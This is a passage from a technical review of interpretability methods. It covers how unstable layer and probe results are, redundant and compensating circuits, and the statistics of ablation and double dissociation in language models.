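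Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found this instability in research on evaluation awareness, or whether a model's activations show that it is being tested. Researchers average the activations on prompts that announce an evaluation and subtract the average on prompts that describe ordinary use. They then measure how well the resulting direction separates new examples at each layer. Manek (2026) had used this method on 11 models and reported that the depth of the layer where separation peaks shifts with model size. The peaks ranged from 2 per cent of the way through the network to the last layer.

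When Noël resampled the test examples, the peak layer moved across a median of 26 per cent of the network and a maximum of 83 per cent. The median is about seven layers in a 28-layer model. Noël concluded that the peak depth may well shift with model size, but that the peak layers are too imprecise to show it. The recommendation is to report the whole distribution of peak layers across resamples. That distribution still leaves out uncertainty from the wording of the prompts that define the direction. In one family of four models, changing only the description of ordinary use changed the correlation between peak score and model size from +0.94 to −0.82.

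Picking the best layer also inflates its score. The best of 12 equally good layers scores about 1.6 standard errors above its true value on average, or 4 percentage points if the standard error is 2.5 points. Noël calls the part of a score that selection alone would produce the "layer-selection floor", and used it to re-examine a study by Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), which found that peak scores rise with model size across 15 models, with a correlation of 0.60. The floor accounted for 30 per cent of the typical score, but it was similar for small and large models, so subtracting it lowered the correlation only to 0.56. The floor could distort a comparison of two tasks more if one has fewer prompts, because that task's scores would be noisier and its peak more inflated.

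Some peaks are fairly stable across model sizes. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), the best layer for a truth probe was at 64 to 80 per cent of depth in all seven sizes of Qwen2.5. This is good evidence that the information is most readable in the later part of these networks. But that range covers four or five layers of a 28-layer model, so a gap of that size between two tasks would need more evidence to count as a real difference.

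### Choosing the layer on test data

Researchers sometimes choose the peak layer using the same data they use to report its score. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured the consequences in models of electrical brain recordings. They trained a linear probe at each internal stage of six models, then chose the best stage once by its score on the test data and once by its score on separate validation data. They tested a trained and an untrained version of each model on three benchmarks, for a total of 36 cases.

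Choosing the stage on the test data instead of the validation data raised the peak score by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In 9 of the 36 cases, an intermediate stage chosen on the test data seemed to beat the output stage, but the stage chosen on validation data scored more than 0.01 below the output stage.

An advantage for an intermediate stage remained in 11 cases. The largest was 0.202, on a task involving imagined movements, but the untrained version of that model had a similar curve, so the peak came from the architecture rather than from training. An untrained network is as useful a control for peak layers as for overlap.

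The inflation can be much smaller. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compared the two ways of choosing among 12 layers per model and found average score differences between 0.001 and 0.019, depending on the task. However, a small difference in score doesn't make the peak's location reliable. If the curve is flat and the test set is large, every layer gives nearly the same score, so the location is arbitrary.

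Validation data can correct the score, but a flat curve still has no real peak. Jeon and colleagues ran the same comparison of a trained and an untrained model twice. Training appeared to improve the score by 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in the other, because the validation scores were nearly tied and different stages were selected.

### Does knowledge sit low and reasoning high?

Several researchers have claimed that language models retrieve knowledge in lower layers and reason in higher ones. Three studies from 2025 support the claim, each with a different method.

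In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Yang, Gao and Wu (2025) gave models the same questions under two instructions. For "fast thinking", the models had to answer with only a single letter, and for "slow thinking" they had to write a long analysis and then a solution. The researchers compared each layer's activations under the two instructions using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same examples. In a Qwen model and a Llama model, the similarity stayed level through the lower layers and fell in the higher ones. They concluded that both modes retrieve knowledge in the lower layers, and that slow thinking adds reasoning in the higher ones.

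The same similarity curve could appear without any reasoning. One instruction calls for a letter and the other for the start of an essay, so the activations have to diverge before the output. A useful control would compare two instructions that require different formats but equally little reasoning, such as answering with a letter and copying out the chosen option. If similarity fell in the same layers, the curve would not be evidence of where reasoning happens.

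Song and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they intervened in the network, removing one layer at a time and measuring the loss of accuracy. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, removing early layers of Llama 3.1 8B reduced accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, while removing later layers barely reduced it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, removing certain middle and deep layers of Qwen3 8B reduced accuracy by more than 50 points.

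But they scored the two tasks differently. For HellaSwag, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the options, while for GSM8K the model had to write out a solution, and a long answer gives a damaged model many more chances to go wrong. Song and colleagues showed that the scoring method alone changes which layers matter. On the same MMLU questions, only the earliest layers mattered when they compared probabilities, but middle and deep layers also mattered when the model generated its answer.

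Their other results fit the claim poorly. When they scored MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, by comparing probabilities, the losses were at most 8 points and occurred only in the early and middle layers. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B depended most on its shallow and middle layers, and layer 6 of 36 was one of the critical layers in Qwen3 8B.

In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) compared 30 recall questions with 30 reasoning questions, which included puzzles about unfamiliar languages. Disabling the parts of Qwen2.5 7B that they linked to recall lowered recall by 15 percentage points and reasoning by 2. Disabling the reasoning parts lowered reasoning by 14 points and recall by 3, while an equally large random ablation lowered each by about 2. This is a double dissociation, although 15 points is only four or five questions.

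The evidence supports separate parts more than separate depths. Fartale and colleagues describe layers 0 to 6 as mainly for recall and layers 17 to 27 as mainly for reasoning. But when they repeated the classification on subsets of the data, only layers 1, 2 and 18 were consistently specialised for reasoning. Fifteen layers were consistently specialised for recall, with a median of layer 11, and all of them were higher than layers 1 and 2.

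Later work tested how much of the apparent difference between knowledge and reasoning comes from the prompts. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained probes to tell three types of reasoning apart, and reached 100 per cent accuracy at layer 32 of 40. Each type came from a different dataset, so the probes could have been recognising the dataset. Accuracy fell to chance when they removed everything in the activations that a linear model could predict from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. This was inevitable, because the dataset labels matched the reasoning labels exactly. The experiment can't show whether the types of reasoning differ internally, but it shows that a perfect score at a late layer isn't evidence that they do.

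Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad avoided this problem by taking knowledge and reasoning subjects from the same benchmark, with the same format, and testing the probe on subjects it hadn't been trained on. In five models with 7 to 31 billion parameters, the probes scored between 0.78 and 0.81. A matched classifier given only the prompt text scored 0.755. The activations' advantage over the text was at most 0.070 and wasn't significant in any model.

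They also located the layer where knowledge and reasoning tasks differed most, relative to the variation within each group. They did this for three sets of tasks, counting layers from 0:

| Model (number of layers) | MMLU-Pro subjects | MMLU subjects | Mixed benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B (32) | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B (32) | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B (32) | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B (64) | 11 | 1 | 5 |
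| Gemma 4 31B (60) | 12 | 23 | 14 |

No model had the same peak for all three sets. A second measure of the difference, which allowed for correlations between activations, always peaked at a different place in the network. On the MMLU subjects, four of the five models peaked in the first four layers, where vocabulary and topic are more likely causes than reasoning. Some of the curves for different sets of tasks were strongly correlated (up to 0.92) even though their peaks differed, which is another reason to compare whole curves.

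These results don't rule out a real difference. When Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad added artificial differences to the activations, a version of their test that adjusted for the prompts' wording missed all ten at sizes up to 2 standard deviations and half at 4. They also measured where the two groups of tasks differ most, which isn't the same as where the model performs the tasks.

Wang and colleagues looked for depth differences across 24 benchmarks in Qwen2.5 7B. Sparsity in the lowest four layers varied between benchmarks, but not significantly between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks (p = 0.19). Much of the variation came from how the prompts ended. After they added "Answer:" to every prompt, the new ranking of benchmarks correlated only 0.37 with the old one. Adjusting for prompt length instead left the ranking nearly unchanged (correlation 0.92).

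They also trained probes to predict the right option before the model began its answer. In three models, probe accuracy on two knowledge benchmarks kept rising through the middle and late layers, higher in the network than the claim would suggest. On two reasoning benchmarks, accuracy stayed near the baseline in two of the models and rose only after about layer 20 in Qwen. The contrast between knowledge and reasoning remained when they swapped the prompt templates.

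These probes can't show where the model retrieves knowledge, since it might recall a fact early and match it to an option later. For many reasoning questions, the model may not have worked out the answer by that point. Wang and colleagues also made no interventions, so they can't tell which layers the answers depend on.

The idea that lower layers handle knowledge and higher layers handle reasoning remains a hypothesis. The studies that support it changed the instructions, the scoring method or the type of question along with the ability being tested, and better-controlled studies found no stable layer that separates the two. A fair test would use matched questions and one scoring method, and estimate the difference in depth directly.

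### A paired bootstrap of the difference

The first step is to replace the peak with a measure that uses the whole curve. If w_l is the loss of accuracy from ablating layer l, beyond the loss from a random control, the average depth is

D = Σ (l × w_l) / Σ w_l.

Suppose a model has 12 layers, and ablating any one of them lowers the score by 30 points, with a standard error of 2.5. The largest measured drop could occur at any layer, but D has a standard error of less than 0.1 layers. Two very different curves can have the same D, so researchers should plot the curves as well.

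D is less suitable for probes, because they can often still read information long after the layer that added it. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026), a study of how models work out what code does, instead records the first layer at which a probe predicts the right answer, and measures the uncertainty with a bootstrap over individual examples.

The test of a depth difference between tasks A and B then has four steps:

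1. Fix the score, the depth measure and any cutoff before comparing the tasks.
2. Draw prompts with replacement. If the tasks share items, such as the same countries, draw items instead and use the same draw for both tasks. If the claim is about abilities, draw whole tasks first and then prompts within them.
3. Repeat the entire analysis on this sample, including any selection of neurons or layers, and calculate D_B − D_A.
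4. Do this about 2,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the differences is the confidence interval.

Using the same items for both tasks can make the test much more sensitive, because an unusual item tends to shift both depths in the same direction. Suppose each depth has a standard error of 2 layers. The difference between the depths has a standard error of 2.8 layers if the errors are independent, and 1.3 layers if they have a correlation of 0.8. A gap of 4 layers is therefore 1.4 standard errors in the first case and 3.2 in the second.

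*From Parameters to Answers* (2026) follows a similar procedure for questions about countries. For each model, the researchers fixed a set of earlier layers and a set of later layers before testing new countries. They averaged the damage from their interventions within each of 24 country pairs and corrected it with a random control. They resampled the pairs 2,000 times, keeping all versions of a question together, and used the same resamples to estimate the difference between the two sets. They also reloaded the models and repeated the runs, but didn't count the repeats as new data.

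The bootstrap works better for an average such as D than for a peak layer or the median of a top-k list, both of which can jump when a few scores change. For these two measures, researchers should also split one task's prompts into two disjoint halves and measure how much the depth differs between them.

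## Can different neurons carry out the same computation?

The neuron lists for two tasks can differ by more than chance, noise or the scoring rule would explain and still belong to one mechanism. This happens when the network can do the same computation in several ways and reliably tends to use a different one for each task's prompts.

### How pruning chooses between equivalents

Suppose neurons 1 and 2 both signal to later layers that a subject is plural, and either one is enough. Zeroing one changes almost nothing, but zeroing both ruins subject-verb agreement. Any score based on removing one neuron at a time will rank both near the bottom.

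Many circuit-finding methods instead prune the model, removing parts one at a time and keeping a part only if its removal changes the output by more than a threshold. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 carry the same signal and the threshold is 0.0010. On one task's prompts, removing neuron 1 changes the output by 0.0009, so the method removes it and then has to keep neuron 2, which now carries the signal alone. On another task's prompts, removing neuron 1 changes the output by 0.0011, so the method keeps it and removes neuron 2. The two circuits now contain different neurons because of a difference of 0.0002. If that difference is consistent, each circuit will be perfectly reproducible, as happens when a sparse probe chooses between near-duplicate neurons. But parts that can do the same job needn't be near-duplicates. One could be a neuron and the other a route through an attention head several layers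 away, so comparing activations won't always reveal them.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for different circuits that do the same task. Their method looks for a small set of connections that can do the task with all other connections set to zero, then searches again with a penalty for reusing the same ones. On the names task, it found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of about 32,500. Both were right on every example, but they shared only 96 connections, a Jaccard overlap of 0.041. Random circuits of those sizes would share about 46. Over 20 searches, the circuits averaged 99.6 per cent accuracy, and only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

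Chen and colleagues' results don't fully establish their conclusion that the alternatives are all active when the model runs normally. The connections outside the first circuit include all but 96 of the second circuit's, yet with only those outside connections the model was right 46 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. So the second circuit can't just take over when the first is gone, either because the 96 shared connections are essential or because the remaining ones interfere. The search also selected circuits for getting the task right, which shows that they can do the task but not that the intact model does it that way.

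A path of three connections scored 87 per cent on its own. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy above 99 per cent, but removing any two cut it to about 31 per cent.

### Components that compensate after ablation

In other cases, the network's response to an ablation hides how much the ablated part contributed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using 1,209 factual prompts and a 7-billion-parameter model. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on another prompt, a later attention layer often contributed more to the model's top answer. Late MLP blocks that normally lower the top answer's logit also lowered it less. For middle layers, these changes together made up for about 70 per cent of the drop in the logit, so ablating a layer that contributes 1.0 would lower the logit by only about 0.3.

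In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that models of several families and sizes compensate when individual attention heads are ablated. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect.

The lists for two tasks can differ because the network compensates for a neuron's loss more on one task than on the other. Suppose a neuron contributes equally to agreement and capitals, but the network compensates for its loss only on capitals. The neuron will then appear on the agreement list but not the capitals list when neurons are chosen by ablation score, however many prompts the researcher uses.

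Researchers have often described compensating components as backups that switch on when needed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they are active all along. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons per model that carried more than half of the preference for the right verdict. They then varied the signal λ in those neurons from +1 (normal) through 0 (no information about the verdict) to −1 (the value for the opposite verdict). The contribution of a later unit r was close to a straight line,

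E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r × λ.

Suppose own_r is −0.5 and γ_r is −1. The unit contributes −1.5 in the normal model, −0.5 when the signal is absent and +0.5 when the signal is reversed. A researcher who saw only the first and last values would think the unit had switched on as a new helper, but it followed the same rule in all three cases. Of the 81 later units tested, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. The evidence covers one kind of question in four models, plus some attention heads in GPT-2 small.

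If this holds more widely, compensating units can already be detected in the intact network, but their scores are often negative. A method that keeps only positive scores, such as Han and colleagues', would miss many of them.

### Counting every circuit in a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) listed all the working circuits in networks small enough to search exhaustively, which nobody can do for a language model. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every possible part of this network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly.

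Méloux and colleagues found that knowing a circuit didn't determine which algorithm it carried out. For example, XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", which use different intermediate steps. When they matched neurons to logical steps, they found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. In further networks, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five, and no network had exactly one.

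There are fewer independent mechanisms than these counts suggest. With only six hidden neurons, the 85 circuits must overlap heavily, and adding a harmless connection to a working circuit produces another one. The number of readings also fell as the networks learned more functions at once, up to four. Language models learn many tasks, so they may allow fewer alternatives. The researchers accept that large models may differ, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale should show why.

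### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in pretrained language models. Each prompt had five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again, after which the model had to produce the target. The rule is the same whether the words are rare or common, so any difference between the circuits for rare and common words comes from word frequency or from how the circuits were extracted.

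They used four frequency bands, matched for word length, and a fifth set that mixed the bands in natural proportions. Three batches of prompts for each set and five Pythia models gave 75 circuits. They pruned connections between components, and chose the threshold on the mixed set so that it wouldn't favour any band.

In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits for different bands had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.366, only slightly below the 0.385 overlap between two circuits for the same band. If the circuits are about equal in size, the ratio R is roughly 0.96, so most of the apparent specialisation was noise from repeated extraction. A small, reproducible difference between bands remained in every model. In all five models, circuits for rarer words also worked better on common words than circuits for common words did on rarer ones, by 5 to 20 percentage points.

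To test whether that difference mattered, they started with the connections common to all five sets and added those found in only one. In the largest model, the additions raised accuracy by 0.756 on the band they came from and by 0.733 on the other bands. Transfer efficiency, the second gain divided by the first, was 97 per cent. It was 81 per cent in the smallest model and at least 93 per cent in the other models.

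In an interchange intervention, the researchers copied the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band into a run on a prompt from another. If both bands represent the answer in the same form, the model should output the first prompt's target. The four larger models did so at least 94 per cent of the time, and crossing bands made almost no difference. But the best results came from late layers, where the answer was probably already present, so the test can't rule out different computations in earlier layers.

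The one difference was that the model's prediction settled later for rare words, at 78 to 90 per cent of the way through the network, compared with 61 to 72 per cent for common words. In the largest model the gap was about seven of 24 layers. The depth at which predictions settle can therefore differ substantially between conditions even when their circuits are interchangeable.

The result depends on evaluating circuits strictly. If only one of a head's 100 outgoing connections belongs to the circuit, edge-level evaluation keeps that one, while source-level evaluation keeps all 100. Source-level evaluation raised the accuracy of the connections common to all five sets by 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest. With so many extra connections, separate circuits could also appear interchangeable. Studies of neuron lists face the same risk, since keeping a neuron normally keeps all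 its outgoing connections.

A test that always finds sharing would be worthless, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a case with two known mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on prompts whose first token selected the rule. Under one rule the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and under the other it had to ignore the prompt and recall a memorised pairing. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating attention heads damaged only copying and ablating MLP blocks damaged only recall. The same procedure detected the separation in all six:

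| | Word-frequency bands, largest Pythia model | Copying and recall rules, six small models |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap, same condition | 0.385 | 0.789 |
| Jaccard overlap, different conditions | 0.366 | 0.211 |
| Transfer efficiency | 97% | −6% |

The negative figure means that connections specific to one rule slightly harmed performance on the other.

This control makes the main result much more convincing, but it is an easy case because one rule is in the attention heads and the other is in the MLP blocks. The transfer test could also reliably detect an own-band advantage only if it was at least 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model. The observed advantages were 0.016 to 0.029 and statistically significant in all five models. They shrank to 0.012 or less with zero ablation, but zeroing left the three largest models with almost no accuracy to compare. Slight specialisation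 therefore remains possible.

The circuits consisted of connections between whole components, which is a more serious limit for claims about neurons. An MLP block that appears in every circuit could still use different neurons for rare and common words. The study also covered only one model family, although a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement gave transfer efficiencies of 94 to 99 per cent.

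### Every subset of twelve neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines redundancy among individual neurons, starting from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. When asked a riddle about *The Lion King*, the model Qwen3 32B answered "Scar", the villain. After Goodfire removed 18 neurons related to the film, it answered "Simba", the hero. Its probability for "Scar" fell to 0.24, compared with 0.91 when 18 random neurons were removed from the same layers. The demonstration showed that the group mattered, but not whether all 18 neurons were necessary or whether removing other neurons would have had the same effect.

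Yavuz used groups of 12 neurons, each with 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. The questions required two steps. For example, to answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", the model has to identify Simba and then Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model rank the intermediate answer above the final one in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activations of random neurons never did.

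The full group was rarely needed to change the preferred answer. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed it had four neurons in Qwen, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama. On some other questions, a single neuron was enough. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed the answer.

Such disjoint subsets need not be two mechanisms. The neurons' effects were roughly additive, so several small contributions could together change which answer the model preferred. Suppose the right answer leads by 2 logits and each of six neurons can reduce that lead by 1. Any three neurons are then enough, so there are ten ways to split the six into two groups that each work. If the lead is 4 logits, five neurons are needed, so any two working groups must share neurons. Consistent with this, disjoint subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases with a lead below 4 logits,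 but in only 4 of 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose that cutoff after seeing some of the data, and identified the disjoint subsets by their effect on logits without checking the text the models would write.

In a separate experiment, a group of neurons passed a random-neuron control for a reason unrelated to the content of the questions. Qwen3 0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the right answer's lead by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. Zeroing the same 12 neurons also reduced the lead by 24 per cent on ten new questions, which makes the group look like a small circuit for capitals.

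But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, the lead hardly changed. The activations had a typical size of 2.53 and typically varied by only 0.12 between questions. Zeroing the neurons removed a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and there was no evidence that the neurons encoded which country or city a question was about. They could still carry something common to all the questions, such as the topic or the two-option format. Substituting values from two-option questions on another subject could tell these apart. The experiments were small, with at most 11 two-step questions per model and only one random group for each question.

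### Redundancy within a task and separation between tasks

A task can have many working circuits, none of which work for another task. Agreement and capitals might each have a thousand, with no circuit able to do both. The neuron circuits that Li and Subramani found varied from example to example but were mostly specific to their tasks. On average, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by 27 to 29 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did, depending on the scoring method. The exception was the names task, where ablating the task's own neuron circuit had no effect.

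Two circuits for the same task may hardly overlap, so the deciding test is whether each circuit also works on the other's task. If the agreement and capitals circuits both work well on each other's prompts, they are interchangeable, however little they overlap. If each works only on its own task, the tasks need different parts of the network. If only one circuit works on both tasks, it may do so just because it is larger, as with the circuits for rare words.

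The test requires circuits that can each do their own task alone, and the neurons in a top-500 list may not be able to. If they can't, the researcher can add each list's neurons to a set of shared components and compare the gains on the two tasks, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did.

When neurons selected for one task have little effect on another, this shows that the tasks need different neurons, but those neurons may still follow the same procedure. The groups of neurons that Yavuz selected for one two-step question reduced the right answer's lead on that question by 1.5 to 1.9 times its original size, but on other questions by only 0.1 to 0.2 times. Yet every question required the same two steps. The neurons may have differed because the facts differed, while the model combined those facts in the same way each time.

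## What can ablation show about whether two sets do different work?

If two sets of neurons do different work, removing each one should damage a different task. Ablation tests this more directly than comparing lists of neurons does. But the damage also depends on how hard each task is, how many neurons the researcher removes, and what replaces their activations.

### Four accuracies and one contrast

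The basic experiment ablates each set in turn and tests both tasks each time, on prompts that played no part in choosing the sets. For the agreement and capitals sets, the results might look like this (invented accuracies, with the change in percentage points in brackets):

| | Agreement | Capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing ablated | 95% | 90% |
| Agreement set ablated | 60% (−35) | 85% (−5) |
| Capitals set ablated | 90% (−5) | 50% (−40) |

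Removing the agreement set harms agreement much more than capitals, which is a single dissociation. Removing the capitals set does the reverse, so together the two results are a double dissociation.

The interaction contrast combines the four drops in one number. Let D(S, T) be the drop in accuracy on task T after ablating set S, with A for agreement and C for capitals. Then

I = [D(A, A) − D(C, A)] + [D(C, C) − D(A, C)].

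The first bracket is how much further performance on the agreement task falls when its own set is ablated than when the capitals set is. The second is the same comparison for the capitals task. Here I = 30 + 35 = 65 points, with a standard error of about 6 points for 200 prompts per task. The same design extends to more tasks, as in Han and colleagues' ablation matrix.

### One shared resource can look like two

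An ablation can make a hard task fail while an easy one survives, even if it damages both equally. Suppose each prompt offers two answers, and the right answer's lead over the wrong one is normally distributed across prompts with a standard deviation of 2 logits. The average lead is 6 logits for agreement and 2 for capitals. If an ablation removes a general-purpose signal and lowers every lead by 2 logits, accuracy falls from 99.9 to 97.7 per cent on agreement and from 84 to 50 per cent on capitals. These results look like a single dissociation, even though every lead fell by the same amount.

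Something similar happens in trained networks. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, trained a small network on regular items, which followed a rule, and irregular items, which didn't. Some items of each kind appeared 20 times as often as others. All the items used the same 100 hidden units. As Bullinaria removed more and more connections at random, the network tended to lose irregular items before regular ones and rare items before frequent ones.

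The interaction contrast has the same problem. Suppose the capitals set is the one whose removal lowers every lead by 2 logits, and removing the agreement set does nothing. Then I = (0 − 2) + (34 − 0) = 32 points when measured in accuracy, but zero when measured in logits. Researchers should therefore report I in both accuracy and logits.

One shared resource can even imitate a double dissociation if one ablation is more severe than the other. Suppose both tasks depend on the same resource, but capitals suffers early and then levels off, while agreement holds up for longer and then collapses:

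| | Agreement | Capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing ablated | 95% | 95% |
| Capitals set ablated, 70% of the resource left | 90% (−5) | 70% (−25) |
| Agreement set ablated, 30% of the resource left | 40% (−55) | 60% (−35) |

Removing each set harms its own task more than the other task, and I is 40 points. But removing the agreement set harms capitals more than removing the capitals set does, so the second bracket of I is negative (25 − 35 = −10). If losing more of a resource never improves performance, damage to a single shared resource can't make both brackets positive. The convincing form of double dissociation is therefore one in which each task is harmed more by removing its own set than by removing the other set.

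### Significant for one task but not the other

Suppose ablating the agreement set lowers agreement by 8 points and capitals by 4, each with a standard error of 3. These results don't show that the set is specific to agreement, even though the first drop is statistically significant (p = 0.008) and the second isn't (p = 0.18). The drops differ by 4 points, with a standard error of 4.2 if the errors are independent (p = 0.35), so the data are compatible with equal damage to both tasks.

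Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, reviewed 513 articles in five leading journals to count how often researchers make this mistake. In 157 of them, the researchers had reason to compare two effects. They tested the difference in 78 of these articles. In the other 79, they inferred a difference at least once from one effect being significant and the other not. A decade later, *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* found the error at least as common in neuroscience.

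The conclusion may still be right. In about a third of the mistaken articles, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues were convinced that the proper test would have been significant. For two neuron sets, the proper test is whether the confidence intervals around both brackets of I lie above zero.

### Choosing random sets for comparison

Removing any 500 neurons may do damage, so researchers also remove random sets for comparison. Each random set should contain the same types of unit as the selected set. It should also have the same number of neurons in each layer, because damage in an early layer affects everything after it.

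The random neurons should also have activations of similar size. Zeroing a neuron changes the residual stream by the size of its activation multiplied by the length of its output weight vector. If that length is 0.4, zeroing an activation of 2.5 changes the stream by 1.0, while zeroing one of 0.05 changes it by 0.02. Many scoring rules favour neurons with large activations, so zeroing an unmatched random set may change the stream much less than zeroing the selected set.

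Comparing the selected set with a single random set is not enough, because a selected set that is no different from random will still do more damage half the time. With m random sets, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 sets. The damage can also vary greatly between random sets. Suppose 459 of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3 8B harm every task when removed. A random set of 500 would include none of them 61 per cent of the time, one 30 per cent of the time, and two or more 9 per cent of the time.

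Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned such comparisons into formal tests. For each published circuit, they drew 100 random circuits and tested whether removing the published circuit does more damage than removing a random one at least 90 per cent of the time. To pass at the 5 per cent level, the published circuit's removal has to do more damage in at least 96 of the 100 comparisons.

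They tested four circuits that researchers had found in small transformers for the names task, the years task, continuing a repeated sequence, and predicting variable names in code documentation. All four passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, but the code documentation circuit failed when the random circuits could include parts of the circuit being tested.

In the removal test, removing the whole model did less damage than removing the circuit on the names and years tasks. This happened when the researchers replaced activations with values from an altered prompt, but not when they used zeros. One likely reason is that replacing everything leaves the model with activations from a single prompt, while replacing only the circuit mixes activations from two. Shi and colleagues concluded that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

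They also proposed three stricter tests:

- whether the circuit performs as well as the full model
- whether performance without the circuit is unrelated to the full model's
- whether every connection in the circuit is needed.

Two circuits that researchers had built into models by hand passed all three tests. Of the four discovered circuits, the one for repeated sequences passed the last two tests, the one for code passed only the last, and the other two passed none. Removing about half of the connections in the years circuit, or a fifth of those in the names circuit, had little effect on how closely the circuit matched the model.

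### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.6 when the subject is plural and 2.4 when it is singular, and the later layers use the difference to choose a verb. On a plural prompt, the three common kinds of ablation do quite different things:

- Zero ablation changes the activation by 2.6. It removes the information about number, along with a large constant signal that other computations may need.
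- Mean ablation sets the activation to 2.5, the average over agreement prompts. It removes the information about number and keeps the constant signal.
- Resample ablation uses the value from the matching singular prompt, 2.4. It replaces the right information with the wrong information.

If the model relies on this neuron alone, mean ablation should reduce its accuracy on the two verb forms to chance, while resample ablation should make it produce the wrong form. Resample ablation could therefore lower accuracy twice as much, even though the neuron's role is the same. A comparison should use the same kind of ablation for both sets and both tasks.

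Zero ablation can make a set look specific when the set contributes only a constant signal, as may have happened with Yavuz's capital-city neurons. The result of mean ablation depends on which prompts are averaged. An average over agreement prompts preserves whatever the neuron does on all of them, such as marking the sentence format, while an average over general text may not.

### Recurrence and specificity in five language models

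Li and Subramani applied several of these tools to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and to Qwen3 4B. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, evaluating true-or-false expressions, the names task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and the easy and challenge parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. They scored components and neurons with two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP. RelP uses layer-wise relevance propagation instead of ordinary gradients.

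For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they listed the 10 per cent of units with the highest scores. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of these lists. They then zeroed the circuit and measured accuracy on 200 other examples. They calculated three quantities:

- Recurrence is the fraction of an example's list that the task's circuit covers.
- Necessity is the accuracy after ablating a random set minus the accuracy after ablating the circuit, divided by the model's normal accuracy. The random set came from outside the circuit and was meant to match it in number and type of unit.
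- The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit minus the average drop from ablating the other five circuits.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median recurrence | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
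| Specificity gap, mean ablation (points) | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

Components recur from example to example but aren't specific to a task, because removing another task's circuit does about as much harm as removing the task's own. Neurons recur less but are more specific to a task, so removing another task's neurons does less harm. Mean ablation, which replaces activations with their averages instead of zero, gave the same pattern. The loss of a constant signal is therefore unlikely to explain it, although the averages came from each task's own altered prompts.

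The specificity gap is one of the two bracketed terms in the interaction contrast, averaged over the other five tasks. The average gap across all six tasks is therefore half the average interaction contrast across the 15 pairs of tasks. For neurons, the average contrast is 59 points with EAP-IG and 54 with RelP. For components, it is 1.4 points with EAP-IG and 11 with RelP. These averages don't show that every pair of tasks has a double dissociation.

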